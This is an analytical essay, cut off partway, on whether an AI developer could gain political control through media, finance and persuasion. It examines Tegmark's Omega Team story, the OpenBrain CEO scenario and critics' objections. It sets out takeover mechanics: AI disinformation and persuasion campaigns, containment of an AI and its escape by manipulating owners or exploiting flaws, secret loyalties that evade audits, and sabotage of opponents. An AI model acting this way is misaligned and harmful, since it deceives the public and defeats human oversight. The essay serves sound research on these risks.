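# Could one AI developer take control through media, finance and persuasion? The scenarios, their critics and the evidence

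## What the argument claims and what it has to assume

Several writers have argued that a company with a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could gain control of a country, or even the world, without using force. The company would sell what its AI makes, spend the income on media, and use the media to change people's beliefs enough to bring its chosen candidates and policies to power. The best-known version is the story of the fictional Omega Team, which opens the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). Nautilus published an excerpt as *The Last Invention of Man*.

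Some people inside the industry share the worry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI companies are themselves a risk and that they could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He later told a podcast that power had gathered in a few such companies "almost overnight, almost by accident" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

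The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. Its profile *Extreme power concentration* describes three routes by which a few people might come to make all the important decisions. They might seize existing institutions, for instance in a coup with automated weapons; grow rich enough to influence or bypass those institutions; or damage other people's ability to understand what is going on and organise against it, which the profile calls epistemic interference. The argument about media and money combines the second and third routes and mostly leaves out the first. That combination is demanding, because 80,000 Hours thinks interference alone probably would not be enough. It also considers interference the least studied of the three.

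### Where the ideas come from

The argument starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

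The explosion could turn a small head start into a big one. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, a developer six months ahead has an AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI 64 times as capable.

Most of the other vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking that matters, according to the definition Andy Fitch put to Bostrom in the interview *Letter from Utopia*. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's chapter summary (2014), defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whoever has one could set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency for the whole world.

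This definition names a result but not the size of the lead needed to produce it, so nobody can tell from a company's accounts whether it has a decisive advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which the holder must have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. A company that owned the world's most popular news channels would fail that test as long as a government could send police to its data centres. Income, viewing hours and votes can be counted, but *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique that restates Bostrom's case as numbered propositions, objects that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify.

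Bostrom included money and persuasion in his list of dangerous abilities three years before Tegmark's story. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would win it support and steer people towards the actions it wanted, and economic productivity would pay for the rest. But Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, and a studio that outsells Disney would fall far short of that.

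The computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected the step from intelligence to power in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom reasons that a small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis answers that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer may be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. A smarter AI might still earn more or persuade better, but the objection means that someone has to show this separately for each ability.

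### People taking power, and AI taking power

Bostrom's list describes an AI that acts for itself. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" for that case, in which AI systems seize power and humans lose it. In the argument about media and money, the AI is an obedient tool that its owners use to take power over everyone else. The owners face different risks, since employees may talk, courts may intervene, and the AI may disobey.

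The last problem is whether the developer can control its own AI, which Good recognised in 1965. His ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Tegmark's fictional team keeps its AI off the internet to avoid losing control of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, expects advanced systems to have goals of their own and concludes that using them to gain a decisive advantage may be a fundamentally flawed strategy. Its open questions include whether a project could gain such an advantage through propaganda and persuasion alone. 80,000 Hours suggests that the fear of an AI turning on them could deter people from using it to attempt a power grab.

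An AI might also refuse to help. Anthropic publishes *Claude's constitution*, which describes how its Claude models ought to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, quotes the constitution's rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when Anthropic asks. But the rule is a limited safeguard against the company, because a developer that wanted a more compliant model could train one. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges there that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

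A human takeover would not necessarily be milder than an AI takeover. Tegmark gives his team idealistic motives, but *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, from the research group Forethought, points out that a person who has decided to take over is probably less moral than the average person. The same reasoning counts against an AI that takes over, since its makers have evidently failed to give it good values.

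### The six assumptions

Six assumptions must hold for one developer to use a better AI to gain political control. A different kind of evidence bears on each.

1. A large lead. The developer's best AI stays well ahead of its nearest rival's. Economic research on how technologies spread bears on this, as do measured gaps between the models of competing developers.
2. Income that keeps growing. Sales or trading profits continue to rise after the first easy markets are full. Growth models, market theory and the records of trading firms can test it.
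3. An audience. Large numbers of people choose the company's music, video or news over everything else on offer. Figures on what people actually play, watch and read are the relevant evidence.
4. Persuasion that works. The company's messages change beliefs by a useful amount, and the change lasts. Researchers can measure this in controlled experiments, by showing a message to one randomly chosen group and comparing it with another.
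5. Conversion of opinion into office. Changed beliefs become votes, the votes put the right people in government, and those people then do what the company wants. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, studies that use an accident of history or geography in place of random assignment. One town may receive a broadcaster's signal, for example, while a hill blocks it from the next.
6. No effective discovery or opposition. Nobody with the power to stop the plan finds out in time, or those who find out cannot act. The record of leaks, audits and government action against companies is the place to look.

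The argument depends most on the developer's lead, and sceptics usually start there. In a reply that Grace published with her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano notes that new technologies rarely give a small group a decisive advantage, because the rest of the world is bigger, does more research and catches up. Anyone who expects AI to be different therefore has to explain why. Christiano thinks a sudden, enormous jump in productivity is conceivable but unlikely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rivals could also catch up by stealing a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves) instead of doing the research themselves.

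Increasing income conflicts with keeping a lead, because a technology earns most when many people use it. That is why inventors usually sell or license what they have. Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who could have hoarded it to seek power alone but would probably have been foolish to do so. The scenarios avoid this conflict by having the company sell the AI's products but not the AI itself. Customers who buy a film, for example, learn nothing about how to make one. The company gives up whatever it could have earned by renting out the AI. Its income would also have to grow a great deal, since no company today earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours.

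The assumption that the company needs a mass audience may be the easiest to drop. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a review of research on manipulation, cites 2018 work by Kaj Sotala on what an AI with advanced social skills could do to a handful of people in powerful positions. If manipulating the right few officials is enough, the company doesn't need films or news channels. The plan would then depend much more on persuasion, because the company would have to win over particular people who have their own advisers and rivals, whereas a broadcaster only has to shift the average viewer slightly.

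Grace summarises Bostrom as saying that authorities could easily monitor a very large project but would struggle to trace a small one designed to be secret. Today's leading AI companies are large projects, with data centres that anyone can see. Even if such a company kept its plan secret, its wealth would be visible. Christiano, in the discussion under Grace's post, thinks an economically dominant firm is more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking other people's. 80,000 Hours likewise expects people who hold power now, including voters and journalists, to defend it hard, provided they can tell what is happening. A company that controlled much of the news could make that harder for them to tell.

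The plan needs all six assumptions to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. The probability that all six hold is the product of each one's probability, given that the earlier ones hold. Six assumptions at 90% give 53%, and six at 70% give 12%. These figures are only illustrative, and they give a sceptic limited support. The assumptions are far from independent. An AI that was years ahead of every other would make money, attract viewers, persuade people and hide its owners' activities better than a slightly superior one, so anyone who grants a huge lead should also raise the other five probabilities. The calculation also applies only to this plan. A company that failed to win an audience might still attempt a coup, so a low probability for the media route doesn't measure the danger from concentrated power in general.

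### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Some of what Bostrom and Tegmark had to imagine now exists. AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading developers.

Good's loop, in which AI improves AI, has partly begun, because some of that code is used to build the next models. People can still only forecast whether the loop will run away. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that an intelligence explosion may never happen, or may end quickly and let those behind catch up.

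A conversation with an AI system can shift a person's political views. It is unclear how much further AI persuasion can go, and 80,000 Hours thinks people's defences may already be good enough that AI adds little to what human persuaders can do. More than a billion people already use AI, so an AI developer would not have to build its audience from nothing.

Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense does not yet exist, and the abilities that do exist are spread across several developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models near the top in capability, and Chinese developers release models some months behind them for anyone to download. In Tegmark's excerpt, by contrast, no rival developer ever challenges the Omega Team.

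## The Omega Team story, step by step

In Tegmark's (2017) story in *Life 3.0*, the Omega Team is a research group inside an ordinary AI company. The rest of the staff sell commercial software and see the group as likeable dreamers who are decades away from building a general AI, a view the group encourages. The chief executive chooses its members for ambition and idealism as well as talent, and warns them that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop the project or steal its code. They go ahead anyway because they believe someone less idealistic will build a general AI if they don't.

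The team's AI, Prometheus, begins with poor social skills and many other gaps. The team has focused on one ability, programming AI systems, because it accepts Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. It expects Prometheus to teach itself everything else afterwards.

### From Friday morning to the first million

At nine on a Friday morning, the team starts Prometheus on its own cluster of computers, which holds a copy of much of the web. Their families think they are at a company retreat. Prometheus is slightly worse than its makers at designing AI, but it works so fast that it does the equivalent of thousands of person-years of work. By ten o'clock it has redesigned itself once. At two in the afternoon, version 5.0 far exceeds the team's benchmarks, and by nightfall the team puts version 10.0 to work earning money.

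It starts on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where businesses pay people small sums for chores such as transcribing recordings or classifying images. The customers never meet the workers, so a competent AI can pass for one. Prometheus can do about half the types of task acceptably. It writes a small program for each type, and the team runs the programs on computers rented from Amazon's cloud division, using thousands of accounts it opened months earlier under invented names. Every dollar spent on rental earns more than two dollars from MTurk. Customers pay after about eight hours and the team reinvests, so its money doubles three times a day.

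The doubling soon stops because tasks start to run out and the team can't earn more than about $1 million a day without attracting attention. Tegmark doesn't say how much money the team started with, but we can estimate it roughly from his timetable. On Sunday, less than two days after starting, the team makes $1 million. At three rounds a day, that takes about $330,000 of computer rental per round. Only about four doublings fit in before then, so the first round must have cost around $20,000, which a corporate research group could probably spend without asking anyone.

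### Why the team makes films

Once MTurk is saturated, the team looks for another investment and compares the options by rate of return. MTurk has paid 9% an hour, while an ordinary investor would be pleased with 9% a year.

The team first considers trading shares. Nearly everyone on it has at some point turned down a job building AI for a hedge fund. But regulators in the story have restricted derivatives after a crash the year before. The team also expects Prometheus to earn far less by trading than by selling its own products, even though it would beat other investors. Tegmark reasons that whoever has the only superintelligent AI does better to invest in their own companies than in other people's. Prometheus could hack its way to inside information and buy options on shares that were about to rise, but the team decides that this isn't worth the attention it might draw. Another reason,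 which the team doesn't give, is that a trader's own orders move prices and make large trades less profitable.

Tegmark had ranked trading higher two years earlier. In the Scientific American interview *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he described how the first company with superhuman AI could quickly make its owner the richest person in the world. He listed "outsmarting the stock markets" first, ahead of patents and flooding the web with persuasive articles.

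Computer games look much better to the team. The fantasy game *Skyrim* grossed more than $400 million in its first week in 2011. The team thinks Prometheus could make an equally addictive game in a day, using $1 million of computing, and then pose as human fans to promote it online. If the game brought in $250 million over the following week, the team would have doubled its money eight times in eight days, a return of about 3% an hour. Prometheus could make more games every day, and the team expects to earn $10 billion before long without saturating the market.

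A security specialist talks the others out of making a game, because it might let Prometheus escape. Nobody knows what goals the AI will have after redesigning itself so many times. The MTurk programs are easy to contain because each runs inside "Pandora's Box", a simulated computer with no network connection. The program takes in a recording and produces a transcript, and then the system wipes the memory and reinstalls the program so that it can't learn from one job to the next. A game would need the full hardware of the customer's machine, and a curious player might take the code apart. The same objection rules out most other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

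That leaves products that are valuable, purely digital and simple enough for the team to understand. Films qualify because people watch them rather than run them as programs. The team starts with animation to avoid awkward questions about who the actors are.

Tegmark later points out a weakness in this choice. A film is a file that some program has to open, and hackers have repeatedly hidden working code in such files. Within weeks the team would be releasing too many films to check each one by hand.

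### From $1 million to $100 million a day

Prometheus has to learn film-making first. By Sunday morning it can watch a two-hour film and read its reviews and any book it was based on, all in about a minute. After a few hundred films it is quite good at predicting how different audiences will react. That evening the team watches its first production, an animated comedy in the style of Disney's *Frozen*, and some of them cry at the end. Making the film has used up most of the day's $1 million from MTurk.

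The streaming site opens the following Friday with three series of three episodes each. The first episode of a series is free and the others cost 49 cents each. New episodes appear daily, and within a month the site has dozens of series for every age group, in all the major languages. When a character speaks Italian, the lip movements and even the hand gestures match. The site earns $10 million a day within a month of the launch and overtakes Netflix after two months. After three, it earns more than $100 million a day, and the company is beginning to rival Disney and Time Warner.

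If all that money came from single episodes at full price, people would be buying about 200 million episodes a day. At 45 minutes each, they would be spending roughly 150 million hours a day on a service that did not exist four months before. Production costs are close to zero, so the team can charge very little and advertise heavily, but at such low prices its income depends on an enormous audience.

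Nobody connects the site with the Omega Team. Officially it belongs to a separate media company, which claims to buy its content from small studios in places few journalists will visit, such as Tiruchchirappalli in India and Yakutsk in Siberia. The studios employ only marketing and administrative staff, who tell callers that the production team is somewhere else. The site's success still leads people to speculate that the company has a powerful AI. In the version that Nautilus printed, the team responds with a "fairly successful disinformation campaign", run from a new office in Manhattan, and hires real screenwriters around the world as decoys. It also builds its own data centres through shell companies, so that nobody can detect it from its cloud bills. The people who run the centres think they are providing ordinary commercial computing.

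### Hidden companies and free news

Prometheus can also design better computers, but the team won't let it run robotic factories, again for fear of an escape. Instead, the team hires scientists and engineers at several sites and sends them research reports written by Prometheus, claiming that they come from colleagues at another site. Ordinary research takes years, largely because of trial and error, but these reports supply the answers, so people only need time to understand them and build things. Within two years the company has the best computer hardware in the world, which it keeps secret and uses only to improve Prometheus.

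Other inventions go on sale through companies that have no visible connection to each other, because lawyers hide their common owner behind a series of intermediaries. A South Korean start-up sells a battery that stores twice as much energy as a laptop battery and has half the mass, and a Finnish firm sells a cheap solar panel twice as efficient as its best competitors. A German company announces a wire that superconducts at room temperature. Robots gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other industries. The companies spend a good part of their profits on schools, housing and care for the elderly, often employing people who have lost their jobs, and they donate generously to local politicians.

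The team adds news channels within a year of the first launch. They are free to watch, carry no advertising and lose money by design, since the entertainment business can fund more reporting than any news organisation has ever done. They hire talented investigative journalists on high salaries and pay members of the public for tips. They often break stories that Prometheus found by monitoring the internet, but credit a citizen journalist. In a politically divided country, the team runs a channel for each side under apparently separate owners, buying the side's favourite existing channel where possible. Where a government censors the news, the channels comply at first, and Prometheus advises on whom to flatter, expose or bribe. Competing networks can't make a profit against a free rival with more money, and many sell, usually to a consortium that the team controls.

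About two years after Prometheus's launch, the channels have become the most trusted news sources, and the team starts to use them for persuasion. Many viewers would share its early aims. Films and documentaries dramatise the danger of an accidental nuclear war, and the channels give plenty of airtime to scientists who favour smaller arsenals. To calm a conflict between two countries, the team releases a documentary in each that gives a more balanced account of how the conflict began. News reports identify the people on each side who profit from it. Likeable characters from the enemy country start to appear in entertainment shows.

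Online courses, many of them free, serve a similar purpose. Prometheus adapts them to what each learner already knows and arranges videos into what Tegmark calls "persuasion sequences". Each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch another that is likely to shift it further.

### Slogans, elections and a private world government

A political programme forms around seven slogans: democracy, lower taxes, smaller state social services, lower military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Its hidden purpose is to weaken everyone who holds power except the team. The middle five policies all reduce the power of the state. Democracy gives the team more influence over who governs, because its media reach the voters. Socially responsible companies take over services that governments used to provide.

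Many powerful people object, but they can't agree on what to oppose. Conservatives see their slogans winning, but the tax cuts mostly help their high-tech competitors. The left dislikes the cuts to public services but welcomes disarmament and the fall in poverty. Old industries compete for bailouts, and the media portray them as dinosaurs. Investment firms find that their trading algorithms no longer work because someone always outsmarts them. Prometheus has apparently started trading after all, now that the team no longer needs the income.

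Most voters think their lives are getting better. Tegmark gives a "simple mathematical explanation": the poorest half of the world's people had earned only about 4% of its income, so the companies could win their votes by sharing a modest fraction of the profits. But doubling the incomes of that half would have cost over $3 trillion a year when the book came out. The film business earns $100 million a day, or $36.5 billion a year, so the doubling would cost almost ninety times what the films bring in. The hidden technology companies would have to pay for nearly all of it, which makes them more important to the elections than the films are.

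Parties that adopt the slogans then win landslides in one country after another. They present themselves as the political centre, and almost nobody realises that Prometheus has selected the candidates. The team's companies also set up the Humanitarian Alliance, a non-governmental organisation that coordinates their community projects. The Alliance gives people work on its projects instead of cash, and many come to feel more loyal to it than to their own government. As taxes fall, national budgets shrink, while the Alliance's budget grows far larger than those of all governments combined, and it ends up doing most of what governments did. The takeover does involve some force, because a few dictators resist violently and fall to carefully organised coups or mass uprisings.

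### How long the money can keep doubling

The team's hourly and daily rates are consistent. Growth of 9% an hour multiplies a sum by 7.9 over 24 hours (1.09^24), while doubling every eight hours multiplies it by eight.

Neither rate could last long. Doubling every eight hours for two weeks means 42 doublings, which would turn $1 million into about $4.4 quintillion, roughly 40,000 times the world's annual output. In the story, the doubling stops within days because MTurk runs short of tasks. The team has to find another market each time the last one fills up, and the later markets are bigger but slower.

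| Source of income | Figures in the story | Time to double | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk tasks | $1 becomes more than $2 in about eight hours | 8 hours | Supply of tasks and fear of discovery, at about $1 million a day |
| Computer games (rejected) | $1 million becomes $250 million in eight days | 1 day | Risk that Prometheus escapes |
| Animated series | $10 million a day after one month, $100 million after three | About 18 days | Viewers and their free time |

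The row for games is only the team's forecast, and the row for films shows daily income rather than invested money. Even so, growth slowed about fiftyfold between the first weekend and the third month. Even the slower pace couldn't last, because income that kept doubling every 18 days for another year would reach about $100 trillion a day.

The source of growth also changes. On MTurk, more money buys more computing, which earns more money. A film company with production costs near zero gains little by spending more on production, because it needs more viewers. Superintelligence can make the films better, but people have limited time to watch them.

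### What Tegmark argues and what he assumes

Tegmark gives reasons for most of the team's decisions, but far fewer reasons why those decisions succeed. He explains why the team should sell products before trading shares and avoid selling software. The free news channels also make sense, since a company that doesn't need profits from news can outspend competitors that do.

The self-redesign is the biggest assumption. In the book's fourth chapter, on the intelligence explosion, Tegmark gives three reasons it is possible. The team has far more computing power than a well-written AI would need, so Prometheus can improve many times over by rewriting its software, without waiting months or years for new machines. It also has a copy of much of the internet to learn from. Finally, it is cheap to run. Tegmark imagines an AI that costs $1 million for each hour of human-level work. It would make headlines,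 but it would not improve itself, because human programmers would do the job for much less. An explosion starts only when the AI costs far less than they do, as Prometheus already does when the story begins.

Tegmark also acknowledges that if several companies had software that could do MTurk tasks, competition would push the price of those tasks down to almost nothing. He says the same of every other way the team makes quick money, because the profits are so large only while it has a monopoly on the technology. The story assumes that monopoly from the start. The economist Robin Hanson objects in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, that the book offers little argument for one small team getting so far ahead.

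Tegmark's figures stop after the third month, before the story turns to politics. He doesn't estimate how many viewers change their minds, by how much, or how many votes follow. His one precedent for the entertainment shows is that sympathetic minority characters helped the movements for civil rights and gay rights. That may well be right, but those characters came from many writers and studios over decades, and large numbers of people were campaigning for the same changes.

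The story treats secrecy similarly. The news channels employ some of the best investigative reporters in the world, yet apparently none of them investigates who funds the channels. Thousands of contractors, engineers and lawyers each see a small part of the business and assume that someone else is doing the rest. Dividing the work this way is a sensible way to keep a secret, but evidence of how long secrets of this size last has to come from real cases rather than fiction.

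### Tegmark's own assessment

Tegmark divides an AI-powered takeover into three steps: build human-level AI, use it to create superintelligence, and use or unleash the superintelligence to take over the world. His general argument for the last step is that humans came to dominate other species by outsmarting them, which is close to the reasoning in Bostrom's book that Ernest Davis rejected. Tegmark himself calls such arguments "frustratingly vague and unspecific", so he wrote detailed scenarios in which he and his readers could find the holes. He thinks the scenarios mainly show how little anyone knows, and he does not offer the story as a forecast.

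He chose a fast and dramatic version, though not because he thought it was the most likely. He argues that people who can't convince themselves such a scenario is extremely unlikely should understand it well enough to take precautions. A scenario can easily pass this test, because a plan that depends on six independent assumptions, each 70% likely, still has about a 12% chance of working.

Tegmark notes that well-known researchers disagree about whether an AI would go from below human level to far above it in days, and whether a single power would then control the world. His answer to both questions is that "we simply don't know yet". He thinks the two are connected, because a rapid rise would leave rivals no time to copy the technology, while a rise over decades would give them plenty. He concludes that a group that managed to control an intelligence explosion might be able to take over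 the world in a matter of years.

Tegmark explains in a footnote that he set the story in the economy of 2017 for simplicity, although most researchers then guessed that human-level AI was at least decades away. He expected the plan to become easier as the digital economy grew and people could order more services online with no questions asked.

Tegmark then lists ways the plan might fail. Armed agents could raid the headquarters, arrest the team for threatening national security and take the technology for the government. They might even be posing as federal agents while working for a competitor or a foreign state. He thinks hiding such a large project from state surveillance would have been hard even in 2017 and might well get harder as AI improves.

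The other danger is Prometheus itself, which Tegmark thinks is highly likely to escape. Even if its goal were to help humanity, it could reach that goal faster without cautious owners vetoing its suggestions. It could get out by manipulating one of its owners or exploiting a security flaw. In his version of the escape, Prometheus follows much the same business plan as the team, but faster. It earns its first $1 million on MTurk in a day and goes straight on to the computer games that the team was afraid to sell.

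The chief executive might also turn out to be a tyrant who had hidden his aims until he had enough power to carry them out. Tegmark observes that a leader who cared less about approval and elections could have taken power faster by having Prometheus design weapons that his opponents didn't even understand. In his account, the team chooses the slower media plan partly out of scruple. That makes the story a weaker guide to the behavior of a ruthless company, which might not bother with films or voters.

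### Impett's criticism

Leonardo Impett, a digital-humanities researcher who reviewed the book in New Left Review, calls the story "Asimov-esque". He complains that Tegmark dismisses the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence and treats the laws of physics as the only limit. The story supports his complaint, since Prometheus gets from its first version to its tenth in a day without a failed experiment or a shortage of computer chips.

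Any universal computer can, given enough time and memory, carry out any computation that another can. Tegmark infers from this that intelligence doesn't depend on what the machine is made of, and that it needs only an internet connection and no body. Impett's most technical objection is that the mathematics, which he accepts, doesn't show that a machine can do without a body. He writes in New Left Review that many AI researchers would doubt that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without ever touching it.

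He is right about the logic, since a proof about what computers can calculate does not establish what they can learn from a given set of data. But the doubt has not held up for programming, the ability Prometheus starts with, because AI systems that learned mostly from text and other data, with no body, are already good programmers. The doubt is more reasonable for the later parts of the plan, in which Prometheus works out new physical effects and manufacturing methods from its copy of the web and human engineers find that they work.

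Impett also finds that the book has more about the Milky Way than about machine-learning systems, and even less about their role in global capitalism. The same criticism applies to how the story treats other companies. Amazon owns both MTurk and the cloud service, so it is on both sides of the trade that gives the team its start, yet it never notices, raises its prices or copies the idea. The studios that lose their viewers don't cut prices, sue or build their own AI.

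## Newer scenarios that need fewer conspirators

The Omega Team depends on thousands of contractors, engineers, lawyers and reporters, any of whom might work out who really employs them. Scenarios from 2025 need far fewer people because the company already has customers and contacts in government, and its AI systems do most of the work that Tegmark's team had to hire people to do.

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) describes a takeover that only one person has to plan. Kastner wrote it for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, and reused that scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, and its series of increasingly capable AIs. He also drew heavily on *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

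### The power behind the president

OpenBrain's chief executive founded the company hoping to cure cancer and perhaps make people immortal. By July 2027 he has hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI programmers working around the clock. He expects the government to panic once it understands what is coming, and perhaps to nationalise the company or regulate it out of existence. He wants a good future for humanity and also likes being in control, so he decides not to let the government push him aside.

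He has the company's AIs trained to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve him while they appear to follow the company's official rules. The company's oversight fails to stop him. Each generation of AI then passes the loyalty on to the next. At this stage he hasn't decided whether to use it.

Later in 2027 the president sets up a committee of officials and company representatives to run OpenBrain by vote. The chief executive loses his special access and looks weaker. Some committee members think about grabbing more power, but the AI, now superhumanly persuasive, talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

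In early 2028, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals. The AI and the committee then move against these rivals by lobbying for a single national project, arguing that the country has to stay ahead of China. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national security, to give OpenBrain the rivals' computing power. Officially the companies are equal partners. The other chief executives distrust the arrangement and get permission to audit OpenBrain's AI, but they find nothing, and officials dismiss the executives' remaining suspicions as envy.

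Media influence comes in only after all this. By late 2028 the AI runs or writes the algorithms of most social media sites, and it slightly promotes good stories about the chief executive and demotes bad ones. It also writes speeches for and advises nearly everyone with ambitions, but it does this better for him and his allies, and it quietly sabotages his opponents at important moments. A personality cult grows around him. A politician close to him wins the presidential election and appoints him special adviser, and he gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him.

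Kastner compares him to a shogun ruling on behalf of a powerless emperor. In the scenario, Chinese diplomats first negotiate the division of Earth and space with him, and the two presidents then meet for a handshake. Kastner also sketches a way for him to become president, modelled on Gerald Ford, who was appointed vice president and became president when Richard Nixon resigned.

An earlier draft ended in a military coup. Kastner told readers that he dropped that ending because an AI capable of defeating the human military could probably find a less heavy-handed way to win. In the published version, the chief executive's opponents face a media campaign, but he could still order a coup because the AI has put hidden weaknesses into the Pentagon's autonomous weapons.

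### Four assumptions and an estimate

The AI Futures Project states what has to be true for the story to work:

- Developers learn in time how to give their most advanced AIs the goals they intend.
- Finding out what goals an AI has remains harder than instilling them, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company in one country has a commanding lead.
- The head of that company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity.

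The group acknowledges that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can check an AI's goals, the chief executive can't tell whether it is loyal to him or only using him until it no longer needs him. He would have to be unreasonably confident to go ahead, and the group hopes this will deter people from trying. A reader of the post worried that an AI able to hide its loyalty to a chief executive from the company's checks could hide any other goal from them too.

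It is unclear how hard secret loyalties would be to find. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers have trained AIs with hidden objectives, but so far these have been basic and easy to detect. Auditors could test a model in many situations, study its internal workings or search its training data for anything odd. They might still fail if the company gave them too little access, or if their own AI was much weaker than the one they were examining. A large lead therefore makes the second assumption more plausible as well.

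A "commanding" lead here means three to six months. If AI capability doubles every month, a three-month lead makes the leader's AI eight times as capable as its nearest rival's. If capability doubles every year, the same lead makes it about 19% more capable. So the scenario depends much more on an intelligence explosion than on the length of the lead. It also depends on the explosion happening with little government supervision. The AI Futures Project thinks a takeover by a chief executive would be less likely if alignment proved so hard that the government had to coordinate a slowdown, because officials would then be monitoring the companies from the inside.

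Members of the group estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if AI systems don't take over themselves. For someone who thinks there is an even chance of an AI takeover, the overall range would be 1% to 10%. The estimates cover every way a chief executive might do it, and would be higher if they included small groups. Kastner regards his story as one of a few that are about equally likely. The group calls the estimates guesses and shows no calculation, so they are best read as a sign of how seriously a few well-informed people take the danger.

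### Could small nudges be enough?

A sceptic commenting on the post thought the AI did surprisingly little to bring the chief executive to power. It slightly sabotaged his opponents and slightly biased the media. The sceptic doubted that such subtle measures could raise his odds of success by more than "a Bayes factor of 10", meaning tenfold.

Suppose a chief executive without secretly loyal AIs has a 1% chance of becoming dictator, or odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying his odds by ten gives 10 to 99, a chance of about 9%, so he would still probably fail. The AIs would have to multiply his odds by 99 to give him an even chance.

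The result depends heavily on the chief executive's starting chance. Kastner replied that the chief executive is "not some random guy" and might rise a long way on luck and political skill alone. He also expects the chief executive to get the credit for many of the AI's benefits. If his chance was 10% to begin with, a tenfold increase in the odds would take it to 53%. The sceptic answered that a 10% chance without any secret loyalty would be a serious problem in itself, and that the secret loyalty would then distract from it. That is a reasonable point about which problem to worry about first, but an AI that raised the chance from 10% to 53% would still account for most of the danger.

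The arithmetic also changes if the AI can intervene more than once. Suppose the chief executive must win four independent contests, over the committee, the merger, the election and the president's staff, and has a 50% chance in each. His chance of winning all four is about 6%. If the AI multiplies his odds by ten in each contest, his chance of winning any one rises to 91% and his chance of winning all four rises to 68%. His overall odds increase 32-fold, although no single intervention exceeds the sceptic's limit. But a 50% chance in every contest is generous to him, and each extra intervention gives somebody another chance to notice.

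The sceptic thought that people would notice, because large shifts in power tend to be obvious to those losing it. The sceptic suggested that the AI's subtle actions would be little more powerful or better coordinated than what TikTok could have done a few years ago, and thought TikTok could never have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate into power, even one whose starting position was as strong as the chief executive's. An AI could manipulate the media more blatantly and then discredit anyone who complained, but that would be a different plan from the one in the story.

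Another commenter replied that the AI doesn't need to be vastly superhuman at politics, only as good as the best human politicians. A single robot would have to fight far better than any human to defeat the US Army, but a million robots might do it with expert skill, and OpenBrain's AI consists of millions of copies. Kastner credits a commenter called Daniel with the idea that the AI is distributed and can nudge things all over the internet. He added that an AI with top human political skill would already have "a big shot" if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them.

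This reply exposes a weakness in the TikTok comparison. TikTok chooses which videos people see, but it doesn't write politicians' speeches or advise both sides of a negotiation. The other half of the sceptic's argument is stronger. The rival chief executives in the story notice that something is wrong, and the plan survives only because the government doesn't believe them.

A reader then pointed out that *AI 2027* rates the AI as "wildly superhuman" at politics, and the sceptic agreed that manipulation by an AI this skilled would probably work. The sceptic knew people who doubt that any AI would become so skilled in the first few years of an intelligence explosion, or that such skill would achieve much, but had little sympathy with their view. Another commenter said that a good deal of research covers nudging large groups, but little or none shows an AI getting a particular person to take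 a particular step. The scenario requires both, because the AI has to win over voters and steer the committee and the president. The sceptic called the tenfold limit a low-confidence guess, and nobody in the discussion offered a measurement to replace it.

### Apex AI and the three forces

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration. It includes a scenario in which nobody needs to plan a takeover at the start.

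In 2029 a fictional American company, Apex AI, builds an AI that matches human scientists at AI research. Competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

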